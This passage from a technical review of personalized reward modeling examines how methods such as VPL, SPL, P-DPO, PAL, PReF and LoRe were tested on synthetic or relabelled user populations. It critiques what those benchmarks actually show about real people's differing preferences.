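The result at 25% is not very surprising, because the eight questions provide more information than the encoder needs. If each of eight answers independently has a 75% chance of pointing to the right one of two users, a simple majority vote, with ties broken at random, identifies the user about 93% of the time. Random flips are also the easiest kind of error to average out. A real person might instead prefer detail on medical questions and brevity on everything else, and asking more questions of the wrong kind would not correct for that.

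Questions drawn from the unfiltered data would reveal much less about the user. If only 6% of pairs distinguish the two users, a random set of eight would contain no such pair about 60% of the time, and the model would have to guess. The same problem arose in one of the paper's simulated robot tasks, in which a robot had to learn how each user sorts kitchen objects. Some questions concerned objects that all users would put in the same place, so VPL needed more questions to identify the user, and its accuracy rose with the number it asked.

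A developer could deal with this by choosing the survey questions carefully. Poddar and colleagues propose picking the questions whose answers are expected to reveal most about z. In their simulated control tasks, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. A real product could therefore filter its survey questions too. But Poddar and colleagues also filtered the test pairs in the same way, and no product could filter what users go on to ask.

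The language tests also include no new type of user, since the test pairs come from the same two or four attribute maximizers as the training pairs. Poddar and colleagues describe the flipping test as a check on new users whose preferences resemble those seen in training. A person who weighs honesty against brevity, or who cares about something UltraFeedback does not score, would be a harder case.

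Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the lack of large, realistic datasets of diverse users' opinions as a key limitation. They cite PRISM, which had appeared earlier in 2024, but it is arguably not the large dataset they had in mind. They name more realistic preference data and learning from ordinary conversation instead of a fixed survey as important next steps.

### Swap-guided Preference Learning

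In a March 2026 follow-up, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim found that VPL can fail even on users of this kind. When they trained VPL with newer language models, they observed posterior collapse, a failure already known from other variational methods. The encoder returns nearly the same distribution for every user, and the reward model learns not to use z, so it becomes a pooled model.

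The training objective explains why this can happen. An encoder that returns the prior incurs no penalty, and the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. If z is noisy and unhelpful early in training, the reward model can improve most easily by ignoring it. Kim and Kim also attribute this to the difficulty of compressing a set of long texts into one vector. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, 2026) instead represents the user with a summary that people can interpret.

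Kim and Kim detect collapse by measuring active units, the share of the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably from one user's choices to another's. On UF-P-4, the share was zero for VPL at all three values of β they compared, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Poddar and colleagues set β to zero on the UltraFeedback data, so the penalty could not have pushed their encoder towards the prior. The finding shows that VPL is fragile, but it does not directly contradict the original scores.

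The repair starts from an imaginary user who reverses every choice of an actual one. When VPL worked on Pets, Kim and Kim noticed that the mean of z for the reversed user was roughly the original mean with the sign changed, while the variance stayed the same. In collapsed runs, both were identical for the two users. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), adds a training term that is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match:

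½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and the logarithm of the variance, and the primes mark the reversed user. The term cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η sets the balance between the two parts. SPL also passes z through a series of transformations so that its distribution can take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. These transformations separate the information that changes under reversal from the information that does not. SPL then uses z to rescale and shift the embedding of each response, so that the influence of z can vary from user to user.

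Kim and Kim tested SPL on Pets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. None of the users are real.

| Language model | Test set | Pooled model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Pets | 57.48% | 99.67% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | UF-P-2 | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | UF-P-4 | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Pets | 60.74% | 75.33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | UF-P-2 | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% |
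| Llama 3.1, 8B | UF-P-4 | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% |

The pooled model's 62% on UF-P-2 would be impossible if two equally common users disagreed on every pair, so this cannot be the same test set as in 2024. The training sets also differ. Kim and Kim have 27,818 examples per type of user in both UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, whereas the original filtering left far fewer pairs, with nearly twice as many per user in UF-P-4 as in UF-P-2. Kim and Kim apparently kept many pairs on which the users agree. If both users labelled every pair, a pooled score of 62% means that the users agree on at least about a quarter of them.

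VPL's lead on UF-P-2 is then a tenth of a point, compared with 25 points in the original paper. Collapse cannot fully explain the difference, because about 90% of VPL's units were active in the UF-P-2 runs in the table and the model still did no better than the pooled one. SPL also kept its units active and gained only about one point. A smaller share of disputed pairs would produce this pattern. SPL gained more on UF-P-4, between 4 and 5 points, and it does solve a real training problem there, but the gain shrank to about one point when each user supplied only two to four choices.

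The idea of a reversed user also suits these populations well. The pooled scores on Pets suggest that Kim and Kim used the version with only dog and cat comparisons. Reversing every choice of a dog lover on that dataset produces a cat lover, the other user in the population, whereas reversing all of a real person's choices usually produces someone who likes false and badly written responses. The added training term may still help with real users, since any useful encoder's output must depend on which response a person picked, but the sign change that inspired the term appeared in data where each user's opposite exists. The term's benefit was also uneven on UF-P-4, where removing it lowered SPL's score by about 3 points with the smaller language model and 0.1 with the larger one.

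Kim and Kim also flipped a quarter of the preference labels in UF-P-4, and SPL's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 61.41%. They conclude that parts of their method are essential in real-world settings, where people's choices are noisy. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that SPL tolerates random errors in choices that otherwise exactly follow one of four GPT-4 scores.

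## P-DPO and PAL: two groups with opposite tastes

Like VPL, P-DPO (Li and colleagues) and PAL (Chen and colleagues) learn a user's preferences from choices. Instead of using an encoder, they store a few numbers for each user and adjust them during training along with the rest of the model. Both teams tested their method on the same kind of simulated population, in which most users always prefer the longer of two summaries and the rest always prefer the shorter.

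### A learned vector for each user

P-DPO is a personalized form of DPO. In most of the experiments it puts ten learned vectors in front of the prompt, which work like ten invented words describing the user. Li and colleagues propose two main ways to build this description, which they call the user's embedding. In the individual version it is

e_u = e₀ + o_u

where everyone shares e₀ and the offset o_u belongs to the user. The cluster version is the weighted combination of K shared vectors, which needs far fewer numbers when there are many users, because each of them adds only K weights.

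DPO has no separate scoring network, but it implies a score: how much more likely the trained model is to write a response than the model was before training. In P-DPO this becomes

r(x, y, u) = c · log[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the trained model's probability of writing y, π₀ is the original model's, and c is a constant. Let Δ_u be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, using the user's own embedding, and let Δ₀ be the same difference using a generic embedding. Training minimizes

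−α log σ(Δ_u) − (1 − α) log σ(Δ₀)

where σ is the logistic function. The first term fits each person's choices with that person's embedding. The second fits the same choices with the generic embedding, as if one person had made them all, which is ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. P-DPO uses the generic embedding for anyone new, so by design it treats a new user much as a pooled model would.

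### Ideal points and prototypes

Chen and colleagues offer two versions of PAL, their reward model that describes each user as a weighted mixture of K prototypes. In PAL-A, the score of a response falls with its squared distance from the user's ideal point a_u:

r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

The function f is a network, shared by all users, that learns a space in which the distance between two responses reflects how differently people react to them.

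PAL-B replaces distance with similarity. Each prototype is now a function g of the prompt, which returns the direction that an ideal response to that prompt would have. The user's direction is the weighted average of these, and the score is its inner product with the response's own direction:

r(x, y, u) = f(y) · [w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x)]

A PAL-B prototype can therefore represent a preference for short responses to some prompts and long responses to others. Only the user's weights have to stay the same across prompts.

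Because the weights add up to 1, a model with two prototypes has to learn only one number, between 0 and 1, about a new user.

### Summaries relabelled by length

Li and colleagues kept the posts, pairs of summaries and worker identifiers from the Reddit TL;DR dataset but replaced the workers' choices. They randomly assigned 70% of the workers to prefer the longer summary in every pair and 30% to prefer the shorter. They trained on data from the ten workers with the most comparisons, seven from the majority and three from the minority.

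The accuracy-gap formula is d(1 − p)(1 − 2e). The two groups disagree on every pair, so d is 1, and they never contradict themselves, so e is 0. The majority made 3,371 of the 4,921 test choices by seen users, so p is 0.685. The formula therefore predicts a gap of 31.5 points.

| Model | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO (pooled) | 58.91% | 55.37% |
| P-DPO, individual | 91.04% | 55.34% |
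| P-DPO, cluster with K = 5 | 91.12% | 54.55% |
| PAL-B-Large, K = 2 | 92.82% | 91.63% |

P-DPO beats vanilla DPO by 32.1 points on seen users. This lead closely matches the formula partly by luck, since each model fell 9 or 10 points short of its best possible score. A program that always picked the longer summary would be right 68.5% of the time for seen users without knowing anything about them. Vanilla DPO scored lower because it ranked the longer summary higher in only about three quarters of the pairs, so it was right on 75% of the majority's choices and 25% of the minority's. A program that counted words and knew the user's group would get every pair right, apart from any ties in length.

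Li and colleagues chose length because it let them work out in advance what a perfectly personalized model would do. If a user always chooses the shorter summary, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in score, and the best possible summary is empty. They then generated summaries of 50 posts for each worker. For all three minority workers, P-DPO produced only the end-of-text marker. Since the training data contained no empty summaries, Li and colleagues count this as correct extrapolation.

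The result is impressive as a diagnostic, because the model picked up a rule that nobody had described to it and followed it beyond anything in its training data. But real people who like short summaries stop wanting them shorter at some point, usually when the summary starts to leave out what they need. These simulated users always prefer the shorter summary, even if it is blank.

Chen and colleagues reused this version of the dataset. They state that summary length is the preference, but they present the test under the heading "Experiments on real datasets" and reserve "semi-synthetic" for two other datasets. Their abstract reports the gains on Reddit TL;DR without mentioning that a length rule replaced the workers' choices. The test measures whether PAL predicts preferences, which are synthetic here even though the posts are real.

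Chen and colleagues also set K to 2, the number of groups in the data. With K at 1, the same PAL-B model scored 59.96% on seen users, so the second prototype added almost 33 points. A developer who has to guess K may lose little accuracy on seen users by guessing too high, since the cluster version of P-DPO had room for five types and did as well as the individual version. Guessing too low reduces accuracy more. In one of PAL's simulations, with three true types, accuracy was 91.3% with three prototypes, 84.0% with two and 72.2% with one.

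### New people, but no new tastes

PAL had more information than P-DPO about the unseen users in the last column of the table, where it appears to have a large advantage. PAL received ten labelled choices from each unseen user, while P-DPO received none and fell back on its generic embedding, so P-DPO's 55.34% is in effect a pooled model's score. The paper's abstract reports PAL as 36% more accurate than the previous best method for unseen users, but a fair comparison would have fitted a P-DPO offset to each new user's choices, which nothing in P-DPO's design rules out.

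The two papers also used different people as unseen users. Li and colleagues tested on all the other workers in the validation data, who made 11,373 choices in total. Chen and colleagues selected 31 workers with at least 100 usable comparisons each and assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries.

PAL does succeed at what the test of new users measures, but the test is easy. A single choice reveals whether a user wants long or short summaries, so raising the number of choices from 10 to 100 increased PAL-B-Large's accuracy only from 91.63% to 91.97%. Each unseen user has one of the two tastes that the prototypes already represent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people outside the range of its prototypes, and this test includes no such people.

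Even here, the result depends on the version of PAL. PAL-A-Large scored 90% on seen users but only 72% to 74% on unseen ones, no matter how many choices those users supplied. The right number of prototypes was not enough for it to place new users correctly.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on two more populations. In the first, each of six users had one of the preferences from *Personalized Soups*. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-DPO won 91% of comparisons with vanilla DPO on average, compared with 55% for the merged models against the general-preference model. The task was also easier, because each user wanted one trait instead of three. P-DPO's lowest win rate, 63%, was for the user who wanted very informative responses, perhaps because ordinary training already favors such responses.

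The second population was 20 participants from PRISM, but GPT-4o role-played them as judges. P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of 76 comparisons with vanilla DPO, depending on the version. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 participants were unseen. For them, P-DPO had only the generic embedding and the participant's written profile, and vanilla DPO had the profile too. Any advantage on those ten therefore could not have come from individual preferences learned from choices. Real participants did not judge P-DPO until PRISM-X.

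### Simulated ideal points and colored filters

PAL's numerical simulation follows the method's assumptions more closely than any test described so far. Chen and colleagues draw prototype points and items at random, then place each user's ideal point on a prototype or between prototypes. They measure distance in a space defined by a fixed linear mapping, and each user prefers the item closer to their ideal point. PAL-A, fitted with its own linear mapping, then has to recover a population generated by the PAL-A formula.

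PAL does recover the groups. Using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7 points in one set of runs, and with about 40 choices from a new user, PAL was nearly as accurate as it was for seen users. Chen and colleagues also say in their 2024 preprint that learning several prototypes can do worse than learning one when each user supplies too few choices. This warning is relevant to work with PRISM, where each person gave few ratings.

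Chen and colleagues also prove that the prototypes save data. In the linear version of PAL-A, suppose N users each make m choices and responses are vectors of D numbers. If N is at least on the order of D², the bound on PAL's excess error for seen users shrinks roughly as

√(K / m)

so the number of choices each person must supply grows with the number of prototypes, K. Earlier theory without prototypes had it growing with D, which is usually much larger. A second theorem gives a similar result for new users.

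Excess error here means error beyond that of the best possible model with K prototypes. The theorems cover how quickly PAL approaches that model but not how good the model is. If people don't resemble mixtures of K prototypes, PAL will converge just as quickly on a poor description of them.

In a third dataset, Persona, each synthetic user has one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agrees with statements that belong to that interest and disagrees with all others. With enough choices per user, accuracy approached 100% as K approached the number of interests in the data.

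Pick-a-Filter comes closer to real choices because it starts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people compared AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues divided 234 users into two equal groups and decided that one group liked blue tones and the other red. They colored one image in some of the pairs. For a user in the blue group, half of the altered pairs got a blue filter on the image the user had chosen, and the other half got a red filter on the image the user had rejected.

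The mixture ratio is the share of pairs with a color filter. At the highest ratio, where every pair has one, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%. Real people made the underlying choices, but they made them before the filters were added. Chen and colleagues used each choice to decide where the filter would go, so the color always agrees with the choice. Color and group together are therefore enough to predict the choice, however careless or inconsistent it was. A model can do this without learning the real reasons for the choice, which a personalized model would need to learn.

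Chen and colleagues cite research on human color preferences as their motivation, and it supports the idea that people like different colors. But they assigned users to groups without regard to the users' own tastes, and few people prefer one image to another only because it is bluer.

### Pick-a-Pic and the model with one prototype

The original Pick-a-Pic data has no added second taste. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people could generate images from their own prompts. Users saw two images at a time and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The version used for their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. They trained a pooled model, PickScore, on this data to predict which image people will prefer.

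PickScore scored 68.04% on pairs from the second version of the dataset that do not overlap with its training data. On the same pairs, PAL scored 70.02% when Chen and colleagues trained it on the first version, as PickScore had been, and 70.51% when they trained it on the second. PickScore was slightly ahead on the first version's test set, with 71.85% to PAL's 71.13%. PAL achieved these results efficiently, since it trains about 6 million parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore has almost a billion.

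But Chen and colleagues set K to 1 for this experiment. They write that they can surpass the previous best performance "even using PAL with K = 1", and they cite the result as part of the evidence for their claim that PAL captures the diversity of user preferences.

The 2.5-point lead of PAL with K = 1 over PickScore can't be evidence for that claim, because PAL with one prototype is a pooled model. The weights on the prototypes must add up to one, so every user has a weight of 1 on the only prototype. The formula r(x, y, u) then becomes r(x, y), and any two people get the same score for the same image. The lead must come from something else, such as the network design, the training settings or the additional data. About half a point of it appeared only when PAL trained on the larger dataset.

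The phrase "even using" suggests that more prototypes would do better still. They may, but Chen and colleagues report no such run on Pick-a-Pic. Evidence of personalization would require the same network to do better on the same real choices with several prototypes than with one.

The 2024 preprint by Chen and colleagues makes such a comparison on a trimmed version of the Reddit TL;DR data, using preferences it describes as the workers' own. Accuracy on seen users was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. On the length-relabelled data in the published paper, going from one prototype to two added almost 33 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different versions of PAL and the earlier model was much smaller. But model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a gain of 0.4 points and one of almost 33.

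### Do rubrics explain the missing differences?

Chen and colleagues argue that real datasets give PAL so little to personalize because researchers collected them with strict rubrics, monitored how well the raters performed, and got a disproportionate share of the data from a few people.

This is plausible for Reddit TL;DR. According to the preprint by Chen and colleagues, the researchers who collected the data compared the raters' answers with their own and kept only the raters who agreed with them often enough. Selecting raters this way must remove some differences of taste along with the careless raters.

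The five busy workers whom Dong and colleagues studied still disagreed often enough, though, to leave a personalized model some room to improve on the majority vote. The small PAL model scored about 59%, more than 20 points below the majority vote. It had therefore failed to learn most of what the workers agreed on, and a model like that is unlikely to detect the subtler ways in which they differ.

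The explanation fits Pick-a-Pic less well. Kirstain and colleagues describe a procedure without a rubric, in which users from social media wrote prompts for images they wanted and picked the image they preferred. They present this as an advantage over paid raters, who don't know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The researchers chose to show two images and allow ties partly because raters agreed more in that format, which created some pressure towards agreement, but much less than telling people what to value.

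Chen and colleagues are right that a few people supplied much of the data. By the figures in their appendix, at most 100 users provided about 116,000 of the choices from which they built Pick-a-Filter, roughly a fifth the size of Pick-a-Pic's training set. This limits how well the data represent the public, but it doesn't make the data homogeneous, because those users can still have different tastes. Heavy users are also the most useful for personalization, since a model can learn far more about someone from a thousand choices than from ten.

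The strongest support for homogeneity is a count in the preprint by Chen and colleagues. Of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user had labelled, users disagreed on 701, or 94% agreement. They disagreed on none of the 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with independent judgements by different people. If people had disagreed as often as in the training data, the validation and test sets should have contained about 150 disagreements. The application also generates new images for each user's prompt, so two strangers should seldom see the same pair. Many of these pairs may be duplicate records or the work of one person with two accounts.

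Another result from the same dataset also suggests that agreement isn't near-universal. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they call human experts, to predict users' choices, and the experts scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8% under the same rule, which gives half a point for some ties. If strangers agreed on 94% of pairs, the experts should have done much better. Their low score makes the 94% look unrepresentative, though it doesn't prove that tastes differ, since the experts also lacked the context behind each prompt.

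*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested more directly whether Pick-a-Pic users differ, by fitting a personalized reward model to the choices of 631 of them. Its method, PAT, scores every image on 50 dimensions shared by all users and gives each user a personal weight on each dimension. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, PAT predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% when everyone had the same weights. PAL's experiment on Pick-a-Pic did not include this comparison.

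One reason for caution is that in Pick-a-Pic, the image a user picks stays on the screen for the next comparison, so consecutive pairs often share an image. If some of those pairs are used for training and others for testing, the personal weights can capture features of one image the user liked rather than a lasting taste. This is much less likely with the shared weights. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split would remove the problem.

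Bai and colleagues also tested PAT on five synthetic users whose choices followed a weighted sum of five scores, the same kind of formula that PAT fits. With 100 training pairs per user, accuracy was about 90%, roughly 13 points higher than for the real users.

If PAT's advantage on real choices holds up, Pick-a-Pic users differ in ways that a model can learn, and Chen and colleagues left out those differences when they set K to 1. Even with more prototypes, their model might have missed them. Two prototypes place everyone on a line between two tastes, and even ten allow only nine independent numbers per person. PAT has 50, and its weights can be negative, so one user can be drawn to a quality that another avoids. If people differ a little on many qualities, PAT would capture those differences well, while a model with a few prototypes would represent those people as nearly identical.

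This alternative explains the Pick-a-Pic evidence better than the rubric does, but it remains unconfirmed because none of these papers fitted PAL with several prototypes to the original Pick-a-Pic choices. For Reddit TL;DR, selecting the raters probably did reduce the differences between them, and the small model would have struggled to detect those that remained. Researchers have since tested PAL on PRISM, whose participants rated responses without guidelines, so a rubric could not explain a failure there.

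## PersonalLLM and PReF: users as weighted sums of reward functions

Researchers designed most of the synthetic users described so far to test their own methods. *PersonalLLM* (2024), by Zollo, Siah and colleagues, instead introduced a public benchmark for personalization research, and they had no personalized reward model of their own to test on it. Its users still have exactly the structure assumed by Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), a method Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2025. They also fit LoRe, a closely related method whose published results include a test on these users.

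### Users made from ten reward models

Zollo and colleagues wanted thousands of users with varied tastes, but there were far fewer good reward models than that. They chose ten that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and made each user a different mixture of the ten. A user's score for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the ten models' scores. The weights w belong to the user, are never negative and add up to one. The dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with responses from eight strong language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Every reward model has already scored every response, so creating another user only takes another set of weights.

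The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. The parameter α controls how even they are. When α is large, all users are close to an equal mixture and agree with one another. When it is very small, each user nearly matches one of the ten reward models.

The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated those weights are. It is 1 if one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if the ten share it equally. Its average over users is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α), which is 0.99 at α = 0.001, 0.70 at α = 0.05 (the value in most of the experiments by Zollo and colleagues) and 0.55 at α = 0.1. The population is therefore practically ten discrete types at α = 0.001, and even at α = 0.1 a typical user depends mainly on one or two reward models.

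PersonalLLM treats disagreements between reward models as differences in taste between its simulated users. But developers usually train a reward model to predict what people in general prefer, so when two models disagree about a response, one of them may simply be predicting badly. Zollo and colleagues expected reward models to agree about good and bad responses but to diverge when choosing among several good ones. The models do diverge, but some of the divergence could come from quirks of training that don't reflect anyone's taste.

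### Are the users diverse and realistic?

To check diversity, Zollo and colleagues compared their users with 500 personas, short descriptions of people included in a single reward model's prompt. One of the eight responses won a majority of the PersonalLLM users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with almost 90% for the personas. At least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas.

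The disagreements also follow sensible patterns. Users disagree more about prompts containing words such as "imagine" or "poem" than about prompts beginning with "who" or "when". Most users like responses with educational value, but they differ on length.

Zollo and colleagues checked how realistic the simulated users were with OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that a large sample of Americans had answered. For each question, they subtracted the distance between the simulated users' answers and the real ones from one. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the American population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study.

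This score is weaker evidence than it seems. Ada, a small and early OpenAI model, scored above 0.80 for most demographic groups, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 scored around 0.70, so a high score does not require a good model of people. The score also compares answers one question at a time. Suppose half of Americans say yes to one question and half say yes to another. A simulated population can match both results whether the same people say yes to both questions or different people say yes to each. The score therefore doesn't measure how a person's answers are related, which a personalized model relies on. The survey also covers opinions, not choices between chatbot responses.

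Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They call human evaluation like PRISM's the gold standard, but impractical to repeat throughout a method's development. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose task was to tell 120 dog breeds apart. That task was unrealistic, but hard enough that progress on it carried over to real applications. The analogy is reasonable if PersonalLLM is hard for the same reasons that personalizing for real users is hard. But PersonalLLM removes one of the main difficulties for methods that fit weighted sums.

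### Reward factorization

PReF describes each user's reward as a weighted sum of J base functions:

r(x, y, u) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

All users share the base functions φ, but each user has their own weights λ. Unlike the weights in PersonalLLM, these can be negative. Neither the functions nor the weights are known in advance, so PReF has to learn both from users' choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. If the model is right, the probabilities behind this table are

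P = σ(ΛᵀΦ)

where σ is the logistic function, Λ holds all the users' weights, and Φ holds the difference between the two responses of each pair on every base function. Finding two small matrices whose product reproduces a large one is called matrix factorization, and recommender systems use it to predict film ratings.

Training the base functions and the users' weights together from a random start is unstable, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start with a singular value decomposition, which finds the J patterns that best reproduce the table. They train a network to predict these patterns from the text of the responses, then adjust the network and the users' weights together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. A penalty on large weights keeps this step stable.

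For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only J weights are left to estimate, which is ordinary logistic regression. PReF picks the questions as it goes. If φ is the vector of differences between two responses on the base functions, it looks for the pair with the largest value of

√(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

where the matrix H summarizes what the earlier answers have revealed about each direction in the space of weights. The value is large when the pair differs in a direction about which the user's answers have revealed little so far. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a user needs to answer 10 to 20 such questions. In their tests, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

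### An accidental match

PersonalLLM's formula for a user is the same as PReF's when J is 10, the base functions φ are the ten reward models, and the weights λ are the user's w. Even with a thousand users and a million pairs, the table of score differences has a rank of at most ten, so every row is a weighted sum of the same ten patterns. PReF assumes that real people's preferences have this property, which PersonalLLM users have by definition.

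PersonalLLM and PReF turn scores into choices slightly differently. A PersonalLLM user always picks the response with the higher score. PReF uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the user is only more likely to pick that response. The probability approaches 1 as all the user's weights grow by the same factor, so PersonalLLM's rule is a limiting case of PReF's.

LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits even more closely. It also gives each user a weighted sum of learned base functions, but it requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, like weights from a Dirichlet distribution. This restriction can matter when some users dislike what others like. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on their synthetic personas, who can differ in this way. With one base function, LoRe scored 51%, which is chance, while a model that allows negative weights scored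 89%. LoRe needed a second base function to catch up. In PersonalLLM, no user puts a negative weight on a reward model, so the problem doesn't arise in this form.

Zollo and colleagues did not design their users for such methods. In their experiments, they put a few of a user's past choices into a language model's prompt, or looked up the choices of similar users. The users still match the methods because a weighted sum is an easy way both to make thousands of users out of ten reward models and to describe thousands of users who have each made only a few choices. The match is easy to overlook because a benchmark from another research group looks like a neutral test.

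PersonalLLM's users have the mathematical form that these methods assume, but the methods are not given the number of base functions or the functions themselves, so LoRe can still fail on PersonalLLM. Bose and colleagues choose the number from a range of 2 to 50 by validation on held-out data. LoRe's base functions are also linear in the internal representation of one pretrained reward model, and such functions are not guaranteed to be able to reproduce the ten reward models used to build the users.

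### LoRe on synthetic and real users

Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 seen users with 45 training choices each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each. They also used real choices from 40 Reddit TL;DR workers and 1,286 PRISM participants. They kept the workers' original choices, whereas the tests of P-DPO and PAL relabelled them by length. The table shows the accuracies Bose and colleagues published, averaged over seen and unseen users.

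| Test | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | LoRe's lead over pooled, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 7.4 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 94.1% | 6.6 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 2.8 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 choices per seen user | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 choices per seen user | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 2.8 |
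| PRISM | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 8.5 |

LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM is modest for matched users, even at the setting that Bose and colleagues call "very diverse". Each test pair consists of the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses. Most of the ten reward models are designed to predict general approval and will often agree on which of the two is better, which probably explains why the pooled model does well. A perfect personalized model would score 100%, because these users never contradict themselves. LoRe closed a little over half of the gap between the pooled model's score and 100% at the two lower values of α, and about 40% of it at the highest.

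VPL and PAL, which also infer a hidden description of each user, rarely beat the pooled model on PersonalLLM. So a method that looks for hidden structure in a population will not necessarily succeed, even when that structure is simple. But Bose and colleagues ran both methods largely with the settings from the original implementations, which may not have suited the new data.

Surprisingly, LoRe's lead over the pooled model was larger on PRISM than on any of the matched populations. If this result held up, it would be strong evidence that LoRe does not depend on users built like those in PersonalLLM. It would also be remarkable, because LoRe led by 10 points for unseen participants, who supplied fewer than four training examples each on average.

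The published figures are unreliable, however. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's accuracies, and LoRe's developers indicated in reply that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the numbers. The 71% is most directly in doubt, because PRISM is the only set of real choices that both papers use. On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe with five or more base functions was about 3 points less accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from. It predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorized the training data.

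The Reddit results would be weak evidence of personalization even if they were correct. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of training choices per seen user from 100 to 150, the pooled model gained almost 4 points and LoRe gained less than one, which halved LoRe's lead. If the lead came from learning individual tastes, more choices per person should have helped LoRe at least as much as the pooled model. This suggests that part of the original lead came from learning the workers' shared preferences faster.

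*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tests PReF, LoRe and a new method on PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, and reports that the new method was the most accurate. All three methods represent each user as a weighted sum of shared base functions, so they suit PersonalLLM, whose users are also weighted sums. *PAFO* (2026) draws 100 users from a Dirichlet distribution over ten reward models and lowers α to 0.001 to make the users differ more. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) deliberately matches the users to the method, constructing a low-rank population from PersonalLLM's ten reward scores to test a low-rank method.

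### PReF's role-played users

Shenfeld and colleagues created their own dataset, Attributes, instead of using PersonalLLM. It has seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, polite and rude, or confident and uncertain. Each user prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 possible users. GPT-4o wrote responses with contrasting traits, then chose between them based on a prompt naming the user's two preferred traits. All 84 users judged the same 100 pairs of responses.

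The synthetic users fit the method less closely here than in PersonalLLM, because GPT-4o made their choices and may not have weighed the traits by addition. But a user who wants two of seven traits is easy to write as a weighted sum of seven scores, with a negative weight if the user wants the opposite of a trait. PReF had eight base functions, enough for one per trait. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label what the functions had learned, it returned descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had given the users.

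A pooled model can also learn very little about these traits from this population, because as many users want rude responses as polite ones. PReF's win rate was more than 25 points higher than the pooled reward model's. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, compared with 78%, 80% and 80% for VPL and 56% to 61% for PAL. The paper's text describes these scores as measuring how well each method predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates. Each new user is a new combination of two traits, so the training users will usually have covered each trait separately.

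The second dataset is named after PRISM, but GPT-4o supplied all its preference labels. PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, and PRISM's participants rarely did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore took the participants' survey profiles, selected 2,262 controversial prompts, and had the language model Qwen 2.5 revise an existing response to each prompt to suit a randomly chosen profile. For each pair, GPT-4o then used the profiles of 50 participants to predict which response each of them would prefer. This produced about 110,000 preferences.

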